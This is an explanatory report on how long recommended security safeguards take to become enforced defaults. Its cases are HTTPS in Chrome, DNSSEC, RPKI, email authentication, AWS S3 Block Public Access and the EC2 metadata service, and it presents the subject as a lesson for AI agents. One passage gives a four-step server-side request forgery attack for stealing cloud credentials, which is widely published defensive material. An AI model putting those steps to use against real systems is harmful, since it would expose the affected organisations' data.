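# How long known safeguards take to become enforced defaults, and what this means for AI

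## How the lag is defined and measured

A default is what a product does when its user chooses nothing, such as whether a new online account requires a second proof of identity besides a password, or whether a new storage folder is open to the whole internet. The vendor sets the default, and most customers never revisit it. Safeguards are technical settings or working practices that lower a known risk, and they usually start as advice. A vendor or an official body recommends one and careful users adopt it, but everyone else goes without it until the vendor changes the default. This lag can last months or decades. It matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI models and agents (software that acts on a user's behalf) also publish many of their safeguards as recommendations and optional settings.

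### What a default does to choices

The usual experiment gives one group an option that is already selected, which they may decline (opt-out), and gives another group the same option unselected (opt-in). In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 such datasets, with 73,675 participants and topics ranging from vaccination to electricity pricing. On average, the opt-out version moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.63 after adjusting for multiple results from the same study or article. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

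Results varied considerably around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten were statistically indistinguishable from zero and two were negative. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation. Part of the rest seems to depend on how people interpret the preselected option. Defaults worked better when people took them as the designer's advice (endorsement) or as the existing state of affairs (endowment). Both interpretations plausibly apply to security settings, and they support bad defaults just as well as good ones. A user who finds a protection switched off may conclude that the vendor thinks it unnecessary.

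Later work has cast doubt on the wider research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Defaults are the best-known kind. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 nudge effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this, and the average dropped to 0.04. For "structure" interventions, the category that includes defaults, the average dropped from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, which is too wide to show whether they have any effect.

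Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also got corrected averages near zero, but they named defaults as an exception. They based the exception on the 2019 meta-analysis, so it adds no independent evidence. Defaults do fare better than nudges overall under trim and fill, a common correction that estimates which studies are missing from the published record and adds them back. It cut Szaszi and colleagues' average for nudges to 0.08, but raised Jachimowicz and colleagues' average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their bias tests because the studies vary so much.

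Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the near-zero averages because the correction models assume a symmetrical spread of true effects, and so have to infer a large body of unpublished negative results that nobody has seen. An analysis without that assumption, restricted to the positive results, gives a corrected average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Large field trials show smaller effects. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals but by 1.4 points in 126 trials that two nudge units ran on 23 million people.

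So the default effect is probably real and often large, but the 27-point figure can't be applied to any particular security setting. The dispute also matters less for enforced defaults, the strictest kind, because how many people they cover depends much less on inertia. People in all these experiments could decline the preselected option, whereas an enforced default applies however someone uses the product and can be lifted only by a deliberate act, if at all.

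### Why a default should fail safe

Computer security has an argument for safe defaults that is older than the one based on psychology experiments. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles. One of them is fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless it finds a condition that permits it. They credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965.

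They reason that the designers of a large system will overlook something. If the system grants only what someone has explicitly permitted, the oversight shuts out a legitimate user, who notices quickly. In a system that grants everything not explicitly forbidden, the oversight lets an intruder in, and nobody may notice during normal use.

Log4j, a widely used Java library for writing program logs, is an example of the second design. If logged text contained a suitable lookup instruction, the library would contact the server named in it. An attacker could therefore make a program fetch and run malicious code by sending it text to log. *Better Call Saltzer & Schroeder* (Das Chowdhury, Tahaei and Rashid, 2022) traces the attacks of late 2021 step by step and lists fail-safe defaults among the four principles that developers failed to observe both in Log4j and in the SolarWinds software-update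 attack. Log4j's maintainers turned the lookup off by default in version 2.16.0, after attackers had begun to use it.

Saltzer and Schroeder described their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Another of the eight, psychological acceptability, is that protection should be so easy to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. The two principles can conflict. If a safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate work, users learn to turn it off, which is one defensible reason for a vendor to leave it optional for a while.

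### Four dates and two lags

Four events mark the path from advice to general protection. Each has a date, and the lags are differences between those dates.

| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | R | A vendor, official body or recognised expert group first publicly advises the safeguard |
| Availability | A | Users can first switch it on |
| Default for new users | D | It is on for all new users or resources, without their asking |
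| Enforcement for existing users | E | It also binds the users and resources that were there before |

The default lag is D − R, and the enforcement lag is E − R. Suppose an official body recommends a sign-in safeguard in 2015 (R). A vendor offers it in 2016, turns it on for every new account from 2020 (D), and requires it for older accounts in 2023 (E). The default lag is five years, and the enforcement lag is eight.

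The availability date, A, is in neither formula, but it helps explain the default lag by dividing it into two periods. During the first, A − R, nobody could follow the advice. During the second, D − A, the setting existed but the vendor left it off. In the example, these periods last one year and four years. A long first period suggests an engineering problem, while a long second one suggests a problem of cost, compatibility or will. Sometimes a setting exists for years before anyone recommends it, so A comes before R and users could have had the protection throughout the default lag.

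Vendors often introduce a default in stages, by region or customer type, and announce it on the first day. Because the table uses the word "all", the lag ends only when the last group of new users gets the default. The same caution applies to products that can be used in more than one way. If the web page for creating a storage folder selects the safe setting but the programming interface leaves it off, the safeguard is a default only for people who use the web page.

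A long lag is not always a failure. Some safeguards are breaking changes, meaning they stop existing software from working until its owners adapt it, which takes time.

### Choosing the start date

The lag can be almost any length, depending on the choice of R. In medicine, for example, writers on health policy often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that measured the same thing. Three separate works had arrived at 17 years by coincidence, since each measured something different. One added up delays from original research to use in practice, another traced generations of scientific papers on the care of newborns, and the third timed drugs from discovery to market.

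The first of those figures was also weak because it added up averages from separate studies, one of which had reported a range of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total could be from 17 to 23 years. They also found that only one study measured the lag all the way to actual use. Many measured only to a publication or a guideline, which in computer security would be like measuring only to the date the advice appears.

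In security, too, the start date can be chosen to suit an argument. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of research on safe and secure defaults, observes that another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, a lock that needs two keys, would in modern terms make multi-factor authentication (sign-in with a second proof of identity besides the password) a default. A critic of the industry could therefore measure from 1975 and report a lag of about half a century, while a vendor could measure from the day it first offered the setting and report a year or two. The definition of R rules out both dates, because R marks the first public advice to use that particular safeguard, and a general principle is not yet advice to switch something on. Deciding which expert groups count as recognised, and when two versions of a safeguard are the same one, still takes judgement. Where two start dates are defensible,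 a range is better than a single figure.

### Leaving out the installed base

A vendor can announce a new default while most of its customers remain as exposed as before. The users, machines and resources that predate the change are the installed base, and in a mature product they greatly outnumber new ones.

Cars show how slowly a safeguard spreads when it is required on new products and nobody refits the old ones. US rules have required rear cameras on new cars since May 2018. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) forecasts that 76% of registered vehicles will have cameras in 2028, including those that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. About a quarter would still lack one ten years after the rule. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has been compulsory on new light vehicles since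 September 2011. By 2023 it was standard or optional equipment on 80% of registered vehicles, and the institute does not expect that share to reach 95% until 2034. The lag is long because old cars stay on the road; the National Safety Council puts the average age of a US passenger vehicle at 12.8 years.

A cloud provider can change a setting on every customer's account overnight, unlike a carmaker, which cannot remotely add cameras to cars it has already sold. When old accounts keep the old setting, it is often because the provider chose not to risk breaking them. Amazon's new storage defaults, for example, applied only to newly created resources. In such cases the default lag can look short while the enforcement lag has no end date, so reporting only the default lag would mislead.

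### Counting the safeguards that never became defaults

We will underestimate the lag if we measure only safeguards that have become defaults, because the slowest cases are still optional and would be left out.

In a hypothetical set of five safeguards, three became defaults 2, 4 and 10 years after experts first recommended them, and the other two are still optional after 6 and 12 years. The median lag for the three that became defaults is 4 years, but only two of the five, fewer than half, became defaults within that time.

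Medical statisticians have long faced this problem, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends. *Survival probabilities (the Kaplan-Meier method)* (1998) explains that a patient who joined late may have only one year of follow-up, while one who joined early may already have died after two. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored. Excluding them wastes information, since a safeguard that is still optional after 12 years is good evidence that lags can exceed 12 years.

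The Kaplan-Meier method includes every case for as long as it was observed. At each time when one or more cases stop being optional, n is the number still optional just beforehand and d is the number that stop being optional. The share that remains optional is therefore (n − d)/n. Multiplying these shares together up to a given time gives the estimated proportion of cases still optional at that time (*Kaplan-Meier Estimator*).

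| Years since recommendation | Cases still waiting (n) | What happens | Multiply by | Estimated share still optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One becomes a default | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | One becomes a default | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 3 | Observation of one ends | no change | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | One becomes a default | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 1 | Observation of one ends | no change | 0.30 |

The estimate does not change at year 6, because no safeguard became a default. But one case leaves the pool, so two remain at year 10, when one of them becomes a default and the estimate halves. The median is the time by which half the safeguards have become defaults. If the estimate skips past 0.5, Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* uses the earliest time at which it is 0.5 or lower, which here is year 10. Including the two unfinished cases has moved the median from 4 years to 10.

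An estimate from five cases is fragile. If the six-year-old safeguard became a default next year, the median would fall from 10 years to 7. The method also assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those still under observation, which is the first assumption listed by JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos. A vendor that has publicly refused to change a default would violate this assumption. If the vendor permanently refused to make the six-year-old safeguard a default, the median would stay at 10 years, but the estimated share of safeguards still optional after year 10 would be 0.40 instead of 0.30.

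Kaplan-Meier can account for safeguards that have not yet become enforced defaults only if the dataset includes them, and safeguards that experts once recommended and then forgot are hard to find. Any set of dated cases drawn from well-known changes of default will therefore over-represent successes, and its typical lag is best read as the lag among safeguards that became enforced defaults.

### What research on secure defaults has measured

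Ruohonen's review covers 148 papers from the ACM and IEEE digital libraries. The earliest date from the late 1990s, more than twenty years after Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. More appear from the mid-2010s, largely because internet-connected devices were shipping with weak or well-known passwords. The review sorts the papers by field, motive, design principle and the problems developers met. The principles include switching unneeded functions off, switching security functions on, and falling back to a safe state after an error. The problems include lost performance, dangerous workarounds that developers build when a default gets in their way, and the difficulty of choosing a default that will remain safe.

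There is much less evidence about what people do with defaults. One of the reviewed studies found that participants willingly used a second factor when registration set it up for them, but would not add it afterwards. Another found that 83.2% of students had never changed their passwords. But a study of wireless networks found that owners frequently changed the default configuration. Ruohonen concludes that empirical research is mostly absent and that many claims about user behaviour amount to folklore. The sample includes no studies of organisations and few of cloud configuration, and research on regulation lags behind.

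The review also has no theme on how long a recommended setting takes to become the default, or how many existing users the change leaves out, though it does chart when the papers appeared. Its table of fields lists only one paper under artificial intelligence, and Ruohonen suspects that paper of containing "tortured phrases", odd wording that is often a sign that text was run through paraphrasing software.

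## Web encryption and other late repairs to the internet, 1988 to 2026

The internet's basic protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, date from a time when nearly all users were researchers. The protocols' designers did not treat security as a priority. Later engineers had to add security to a network already in use, and some of their additions are still optional after two decades.

### A network built on trust

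*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) traces this history as a warning for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. It quotes a defender of the internet's early culture, who argued that scholars should not have to "build walls as high as the sky" to have some privacy.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those online. Around the same time Steve Bellovin published a list of flaws in TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. One flaw was that TCP/IP could not verify the return address on a packet of data, so an attacker could send packets that appeared to come from a machine the target trusted. The target's replies went to the trusted machine, where the attacker couldn't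 see them, but they were predictable enough to guess. The attacker could therefore continue the exchange and run commands on the target without logging in.

The managers of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, switched off its old protocol on 1 January 1983, sixteen months after the TCP/IP specifications appeared, and every machine had to use the new one. Replacing a protocol outright was no longer possible once the World Wide Web had brought in millions of users who answered to no common manager, so any repair had to work alongside the unrepaired version.

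### What HTTPS protects

Browsers originally fetched all web pages over HTTP, which sends everything in readable form. Anyone on the path between browser and website, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, can read or change the traffic. Netscape, an early browser maker, developed an encryption layer to prevent this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the main standards body for internet protocols, adopted the layer as TLS in 1999 and published the standard for HTTPS (HTTP carried over TLS) in 2000.

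An HTTPS connection starts with the website presenting a certificate, which states that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name and is signed by a certificate authority that the browser trusts. The browser checks the signature and the name, agrees a secret key with the server, and both sides encrypt what follows. Outsiders then cannot read the messages or alter them unnoticed, and the user knows that the server is the intended one. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) points out that an eavesdropper may still learn the site's name and the length of the messages. HTTPS also does not protect against flaws in the website itself.

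A site can support HTTPS without making it the default. If HTTPS is the default, the server redirects anyone who arrives over HTTP, but that first request is unprotected, and an attacker who intercepts it can prevent the redirect. Sites can tell browsers to use only HTTPS on later visits, and browser makers ship a list of about 106,000 sites whose owners want this from the first visit. For other sites, whether the first request is protected depends on the browser's defaults.

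### Why so many sites still used HTTP in 2017

Seventeen years after the HTTPS standard, most websites still did not use HTTPS by default. Felt and colleagues tested 100 of the most popular non-Google sites in February 2017 and found that 54% supported HTTPS but only 44% used it by default. In a list of about a million sites, 40% supported it and 10% used it by default.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of obstacle to such repairs. Practical obstacles make a safeguard hard to install even though the technology works. The safeguard may slow a system down, interrupt service, or not work with older software. To encrypt their sites, website owners had to buy a certificate, prove their identity to the seller, install the certificate correctly and remember to renew it.

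Economic obstacles arise when the people who could install a safeguard have too little reason to. The payment card industry required HTTPS for transactions, so shops and banks had it. The owner of a news site or a hobby forum would have paid for encryption that mostly benefited readers. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore had argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems often fail because those who could protect them do not bear the losses when they fail. In their example, American banks generally had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. British banks nevertheless suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff could ignore complaints and grew careless.

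A second economic obstacle is that some safeguards are of little use until others adopt them too. HTTPS mostly avoids this problem, because a site that switches to it protects its own visitors at once. That probably helps explain why HTTPS eventually spread further than the other repairs.

### Free certificates, browser warnings and a federal mandate

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), removed most of the practical obstacle to encrypting websites. A program on the web server requests a certificate, completes a test to prove it controls the domain, and installs and renews the certificate automatically. Because no human handles the request, certificates cost so little to issue that Let's Encrypt can give them away. According to ISRG (2025), Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015, its millionth in March 2016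 and its billionth in 2020.

The share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS rose from below 30% to around 80% over about five years. The starting figure is a little uncertain, since the annual letter from ISRG (2025) gives it as 39%. Let's Encrypt accounts for only part of the rise. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which could turn on encryption for many customers at once. For the largest sites, which could always afford certificates, they point to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

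Browser makers could therefore put pressure on site owners to stop using HTTP. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about entering passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages, and in July 2018 Chrome began to label every HTTP page "Not secure". Google had also ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results since 2014. These changes overlapped with the spread of free certificates, so the adoption figures do not show how much each contributed.

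In June 2015 the White House budget office took a more direct route and ordered all public federal websites, old and new, to serve pages only over HTTPS by the end of 2016. About 31% of federal sites used it when the order came out, according to Dark Reading's *White House Calls For Encryption By Default On Federal Websites* (2015). Around the deadline, eighteen months later, 69% of about 1,200 government domains had finished converting, roughly double the earlier share, according to Route Fifty's *Nearly one-third of federal websites haven’t converted to HTTPS* (2017). The 69% covers only main domains. 18F (2017), a government technology team, counted about 1,000 of these that were live, with 26,000 live subdomains beneath them.

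Felt and colleagues predicted in 2017 that smaller sites would need five more years unless there was a breakthrough. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) reports that at least 88% of sites use TLS, and over 60% of those use Let's Encrypt.

### Chrome's change of default in 2026

Google's *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reported that HTTPS had grown from 30–45% of Chrome navigations in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and had barely changed since. The remaining unencrypted visits still mattered because an attacker needs only one. Users could not see many of these visits because the site immediately redirected them to HTTPS. A "Not secure" label appears, if at all, only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

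Chrome had offered a stricter setting since 2022, which tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, asks permission before connecting over HTTP. Few people seek out such settings. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about two million users had ever turned on a similar setting in Firefox, and about a third of them later turned it off. For comparison, the study used a month of data from more than 140 million Firefox users.

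Google announced in October 2025 that it would make the setting Chrome's default a year later, and it did. The change reached users of Enhanced Protection mode earlier in 2026. On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it applied to all users. It covers both existing and new users, but anyone can click through the warning or switch the setting off.

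The default leaves out local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because thousands of homes share the same address and certificate authorities have no single owner to verify. Chrome also does not repeat a warning for a site the user visits regularly. In Google's early figures, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Google says no other browser has yet made these warnings the default for everyone.

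The default lag in Chrome is twelve years, counted from August 2014, when Google advised every site to use HTTPS and introduced the search advantage. It is sixteen years if counted from 2010, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released the browser extension HTTPS Everywhere. The count does not start with the 2000 standard because that explained how to run HTTPS without advising every site to use it. The technology was available throughout. The enforcement lag in Chrome is the same as the default lag because the change also covered existing users.

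People in poorer countries benefited less from the earlier, voluntary spread of HTTPS. In early 2025, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 98.0% of page loads in Denmark used HTTPS, compared with 51.2% in Sudan and an average of 72.2% across ten of the world's least developed countries. They oppose blocking HTTP altogether because that would cut off old sites that nobody maintains. One alternative they suggest is to block only HTTP sites created after a fixed date, but nobody has a reliable way to determine a site's age.

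Once most sites depend on a few browsers and automated certificates, later changes can be much faster. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives website owners just over three months, until 15 March 2027, to replace certificates that rely on a certificate authority's key of one type, ECDSA P-256. After that, Chrome will show users a full-page warning on sites that still use them.

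### Directory, routing and email repairs

DNSSEC protects the domain name system, the directory that translates names into numerical addresses. Without it, an attacker who forges an answer from the directory can send a user to the wrong machine. Domain owners who use DNSSEC sign their entries, and the user's network checks the signatures. Either step achieves little without the other. A signing mistake can also make a domain unreachable for users whose networks check signatures. The current standards date from 2005, yet Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in single digits.

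In 2008 the White House budget office told federal agencies to sign their domains by the end of 2009, but few owners outside government followed. Signing offered them less than HTTPS, which already exposes many false destinations because an impostor usually lacks a valid certificate. The main browsers also did not warn people about unsigned domains.

RPKI addresses a similar weakness in routing. Networks announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and originally they accepted these announcements without checking them. A network that announced somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, could receive traffic meant for those addresses. With RPKI, the holder of a block signs a statement naming the network entitled to announce it, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict the statement. Coverage has only recently reached 50%. A few large carriers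 handle much of the world's traffic, which probably makes coordination easier than it is among millions of domain owners.

Email had its own version of Bellovin's problem, since senders could write any address in the "From" line. Two standards from the 2000s partly address this. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a signature that the receiving server can verify. But a message can pass either check for a domain other than the one the reader sees. DMARC, which a group including Google, Yahoo and Microsoft published in 2012, requires a message to pass a check for the visible domain. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails, send it to the spam folder, or do nothing.

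SPF, DKIM and DMARC remained voluntary for most senders until Google and Yahoo, two of the largest mailbox providers, announced in October 2023 that they would require all three from bulk senders starting in February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. It first delayed some of the mail that broke the rules and later began to reject it. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%.

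That is a large effect for a twelve-year-old safeguard, but the figure is Google's own and counts unauthenticated mail, not fraud. Criminals can register their own domains and authenticate the mail they send from them. Senders can also satisfy the DMARC rule with a policy that asks receivers to take no action on mail that fails the check, which leaves their domains easier to impersonate than if they asked receivers to reject it.

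The four repairs differ most in whether a few organisations can afford to refuse traffic that lacks the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Standard published | Adoption | Who could refuse traffic without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | At least 88% of sites | Browser makers; Chrome now warns first |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% | Network operators, who would cut their users off from most domains |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% | Large carriers |
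| DMARC for email | 2012 | Compulsory for bulk mail to Gmail and Yahoo since 2024 | Large mailbox providers |

Eighteen years after the federal order, DNSSEC is still optional for most domains. It is one of the unfinished cases that a count of successful defaults would leave out.

### When waiting is justified

Anderson and Moore's argument suggests that delay is usually a failure of incentives. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft used similar economics to argue that users are rational to reject much security advice, because the effort of following it outweighs the losses it prevents. If the roughly 180 million American adults then online each spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the annual cost would be about $16 billion, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage. Herley estimated that this was around a hundred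 times all the losses from phishing, the fraud that such checks are meant to prevent.

Estimates of phishing losses are rough, and the calculation omits harms such as distress and time spent recovering an account, but a factor of a hundred leaves plenty of room for error. Herley also observed that almost all the certificate warnings users saw were false alarms, usually caused by a site owner's mistake. People who learn to click through these warnings will probably click through a real one.

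This objection applies mainly to safeguards that require repeated attention. A free certificate that renews itself requires no effort from the visitor, so Herley's calculation gives no reason to delay it, but the calculation does support delaying a browser warning until the warning would be rare. In 2015, when more than half of Chrome's navigations used HTTP, asking users for permission at every new HTTP site would have been close to useless.

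Organisations can enforce a practice before testing it, as many did with compulsory password changes. For decades, many employers made staff choose a new password every few months, on the theory that a stolen password would soon stop working. But people tend to make small, predictable changes, such as raising a number at the end by one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. When they could test guesses offline, they could work out a later password from an earlier one within seconds for 41% of accounts. For 17% of accounts, five guesses at the login page were enough.

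The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's technical guidance, advised against routine password changes in 2017, recommending a change only when there was evidence of a compromise. In 2025 it prohibited routine changes for systems that follow its standard. By then employers had put their staff through years of password changes for little benefit, and many had written the practice into policies and contracts that stayed in force after NIST advised against it. A longer delay before routine changes became the default would have been better, provided somebody had used the time to test whether they improved security.

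The same test applies to the wait for HTTPS. Google had good reason not to warn everyone in 2015, and some reason even after 2020, when HTTPS use levelled off. Local devices still caused many false alarms, and Chrome's setting could not exclude them until 2024. The delay from 2000 to 2014 is harder to defend. Encryption took more of a server's capacity then, but certificates were also expensive and difficult to use, which the industry could have fixed. ISRG, founded in 2013 and backed at first by five sponsors, issued its first free certificate two years later.

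## Cloud storage and server credentials, 2017 to 2026

Chrome can only warn people about websites that lack encryption, but a cloud provider can change its customers' settings itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, still took more than four years to make one recommended safeguard the default for all new storage. AWS recommended a second safeguard, for servers, in 2019, and in 2026 new servers can still start without it. In both cases, AWS left the settings on existing storage and servers unchanged.

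### How a storage bucket becomes public

S3, the AWS storage service, stores files in containers called buckets. Only the account that owns a new bucket can read it, but the owner can open it to others.

An access control list (ACL), the older way to grant access, applies to a bucket or a single file. It gives particular accounts or groups permission to read or write, and one of the available groups is everyone on the internet. A bucket policy is a set of rules for the whole bucket, and those rules can have conditions, such as accepting requests only from certain network addresses. A rule that lets anyone read the bucket without conditions makes it public.

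Some owners make a bucket public on purpose, for instance to hold the images on a website, but others do it by accident. An administrator who checks only the bucket policy can miss a file that an upload program has made public through the file's ACL. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), a study by a company that sells monitoring software, attributes such mistakes to the difficulty of writing precise permissions. A team that keeps getting "access denied" errors may loosen the rules to get on with its work.

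The security company Rapid7 (2018) had written about open buckets as early as 2013. By November 2018 the trade site AWSInsider (2018) was describing a "rash of data leaks" from badly managed ones. AWS had first tried to make exposure easier to notice. In November 2017 it added a label for public buckets, moved them to the top of the customer's list and released tools for checking permissions. The label could help only if somebody looked at the page it was on, and none of these measures seemed to work, according to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*.

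Amazon has always pointed out that S3 buckets are private unless a customer opens them, and TechTarget agrees that the leaks were not Amazon's fault. They are right by the fail-safe standard, under which a system denies access until someone grants it. But S3 did little to stop people from granting access by mistake.

### The four Block Public Access settings

On 15 November 2018, AWS released Block Public Access, which overrides any ACL or policy that would make a bucket public. It has four switches, two for ACLs and two for policies.

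| | Stops new public access | Also cancels existing public access |
|---|---|---|
| ACLs | Rejects any attempt to add a public ACL | Ignores every public ACL, old or new |
| Bucket policies | Rejects any new policy that grants public access | Limits a bucket with a public policy to its owner and AWS's own services |

The switches in the left column cannot break anything that already works, although a program that tries to upload a public file will get an error. The switches in the right column can take a live website offline, so AWS told customers in its launch post, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, to test their applications after applying them. An administrator can apply the switches to one bucket or to a whole account, and changing a single bucket cannot undo an account-wide block.

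The post recommended all four switches for any use except web hosting. From the first day, the AWS console (the website where customers manage their accounts) turned them on for each new bucket. But many companies create buckets with scripts that call AWS's programming interface directly, and for more than four years, buckets created that way started with the switches off.

AWS closed this gap in April 2023. It announced the change on 13 December 2022, began rolling it out on 5 April and finished in every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023). All new buckets now have the four switches on and ACLs disabled, however the customer creates them. According to *Heads-Up*, AWS's advance notice, a customer who needs a public bucket has to create it as usual and then remove the block with a separate command, which requires its own permission. Until then, any attempt to add a public policy fails with an error.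 The block is an enforced default because an accidental change no longer opens the bucket.

The change would also break any script that created a bucket and immediately made it public. AWS gave customers just under four months to adapt. If that was enough time in 2023, it is hard to see why the change had to wait more than four years, though the console default may have reduced the number of such scripts in the meantime.

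Existing buckets kept their old settings. Some were serving websites, and AWS could not easily tell which buckets were public by mistake. An owner can apply the block to old buckets, and a company can now do so across all its AWS accounts with one policy, but it has to opt in.

Microsoft made a similar change slightly later than Amazon. Storage accounts created after November 2023 on Azure, its cloud service, block public access by default (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*). Google Cloud lets customers block public access at any level from a single bucket to an entire organisation.

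### How a server gets its own credentials

The other case concerns EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, called instances. A program on an instance often needs to use other AWS services, for example to read files from S3, and must prove that it has permission. Developers used to copy a long-lived credential into the program's code. Anyone who later saw the code could use the credential, possibly for years.

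The instance metadata service removes the need for this. An administrator gives the instance a role, which is a set of permissions. The metadata service answers at a fixed network address, 169.254.169.254, that only software on the instance can reach. In version 1, a program sends this address the kind of web request a browser uses to fetch a page, and gets back temporary credentials for the role. AWS replaces them frequently, so a stolen set soon expires.

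Version 1 accepts any request that comes from the instance. An outsider cannot send one directly, but can sometimes trick a program on the instance into doing it. Suppose a website shows a preview of any link its visitors submit:

1. The attacker submits the address of the metadata service as the link.
2. The website's server fetches that address. The request comes from the instance itself, so the metadata service returns the credentials.
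3. The website displays them as the preview.
4. The attacker uses them from another computer, with all the permissions of the server's role.

This is server-side request forgery (SSRF). The flaw is in the website's code, but the metadata service determines how much damage it can do.

### Early warnings and the Capital One breach

Riancho (2014) demonstrated the attack in *Pivoting in Amazon Clouds* and released tools that automated it. Riancho still recommended the metadata service over putting credentials in source code, which was riskier, but wrote that it would be nice to see Amazon move to a safer way of delivering them. Customers could not make that change themselves, but they could limit each role's permissions to reduce what a thief could do, or set firewall rules on the server to restrict access to the metadata service.

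Daemonology's *EC2's most dangerous feature* (2016) raised a different objection, that even a program the administrator had carefully confined could fetch the server's credentials. Programs fetched them by web request. Operating systems have elaborate controls over which programs may read which files, but few restrict who can send a web request. The post proposed delivering the credentials as files instead, so that ordinary file permissions would apply. It also predicted the problem would last "for years to come" even if Amazon started work at once, because so much software relied on the existing method.

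Of Amazon's main competitors, Google made a protection mandatory in 2013 and Microsoft did so in 2017, according to a letter from two US senators that CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports. Both refuse a metadata request unless it includes a particular header, a line of extra information sent along with the address. In the link-preview attack, the attacker controls only the address, so the request lacks the header and fails. The decision was probably easier for Google and Microsoft than for Amazon, whose service was older and had more customer scripts depending on it.

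In July 2019 the American bank Capital One disclosed that someone had stolen personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The attacker got in through a misconfigured web application firewall, a program that filters traffic on its way to a website. The firewall ran on a rented AWS server, and the attacker could make it pass requests to the metadata service. Krebs on Security (2019) explains that the firewall's role had far more permissions than it needed. With that role's credentials, the attacker could list and read the files in any of the bank's buckets. The FBI arrested a former AWS engineer that month.

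Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by not protecting its servers against a known attack, server-side request forgery (SSRF). Wyden's office released an email with *Wyden and Warren to FTC* as evidence that Amazon had known about the problem beforehand. AWS's chief security officer had already told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". AWS blamed the bank's firewall settings and overly broad permissions, and said that someone with that much access could have used other methods.

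AWS was right about the permissions, since the same stolen credentials would have exposed much less with a narrower role. But AWS had designed the service that supplied those credentials, and safe defaults are meant to protect customers from their own mistakes. The senators' comparison with Google and Microsoft is also weaker than it looks. According to an AWS post published after the breach, firewalls of this kind usually pass on every header they receive, so an attacker who knew which header the metadata service required might have added it.

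### What version 2 changed

AWS released version 2 in November 2019, four months after the bank's announcement. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes how it works. A program must first send a PUT request, a type normally used for uploading data, and receives a secret token in reply. The program then includes the token as a header in each request for credentials or other information. The token lasts at most six hours and works only on the instance that obtained it. In the link-preview attack, the website sends a single fetch request without a token, so it receives no credentials.

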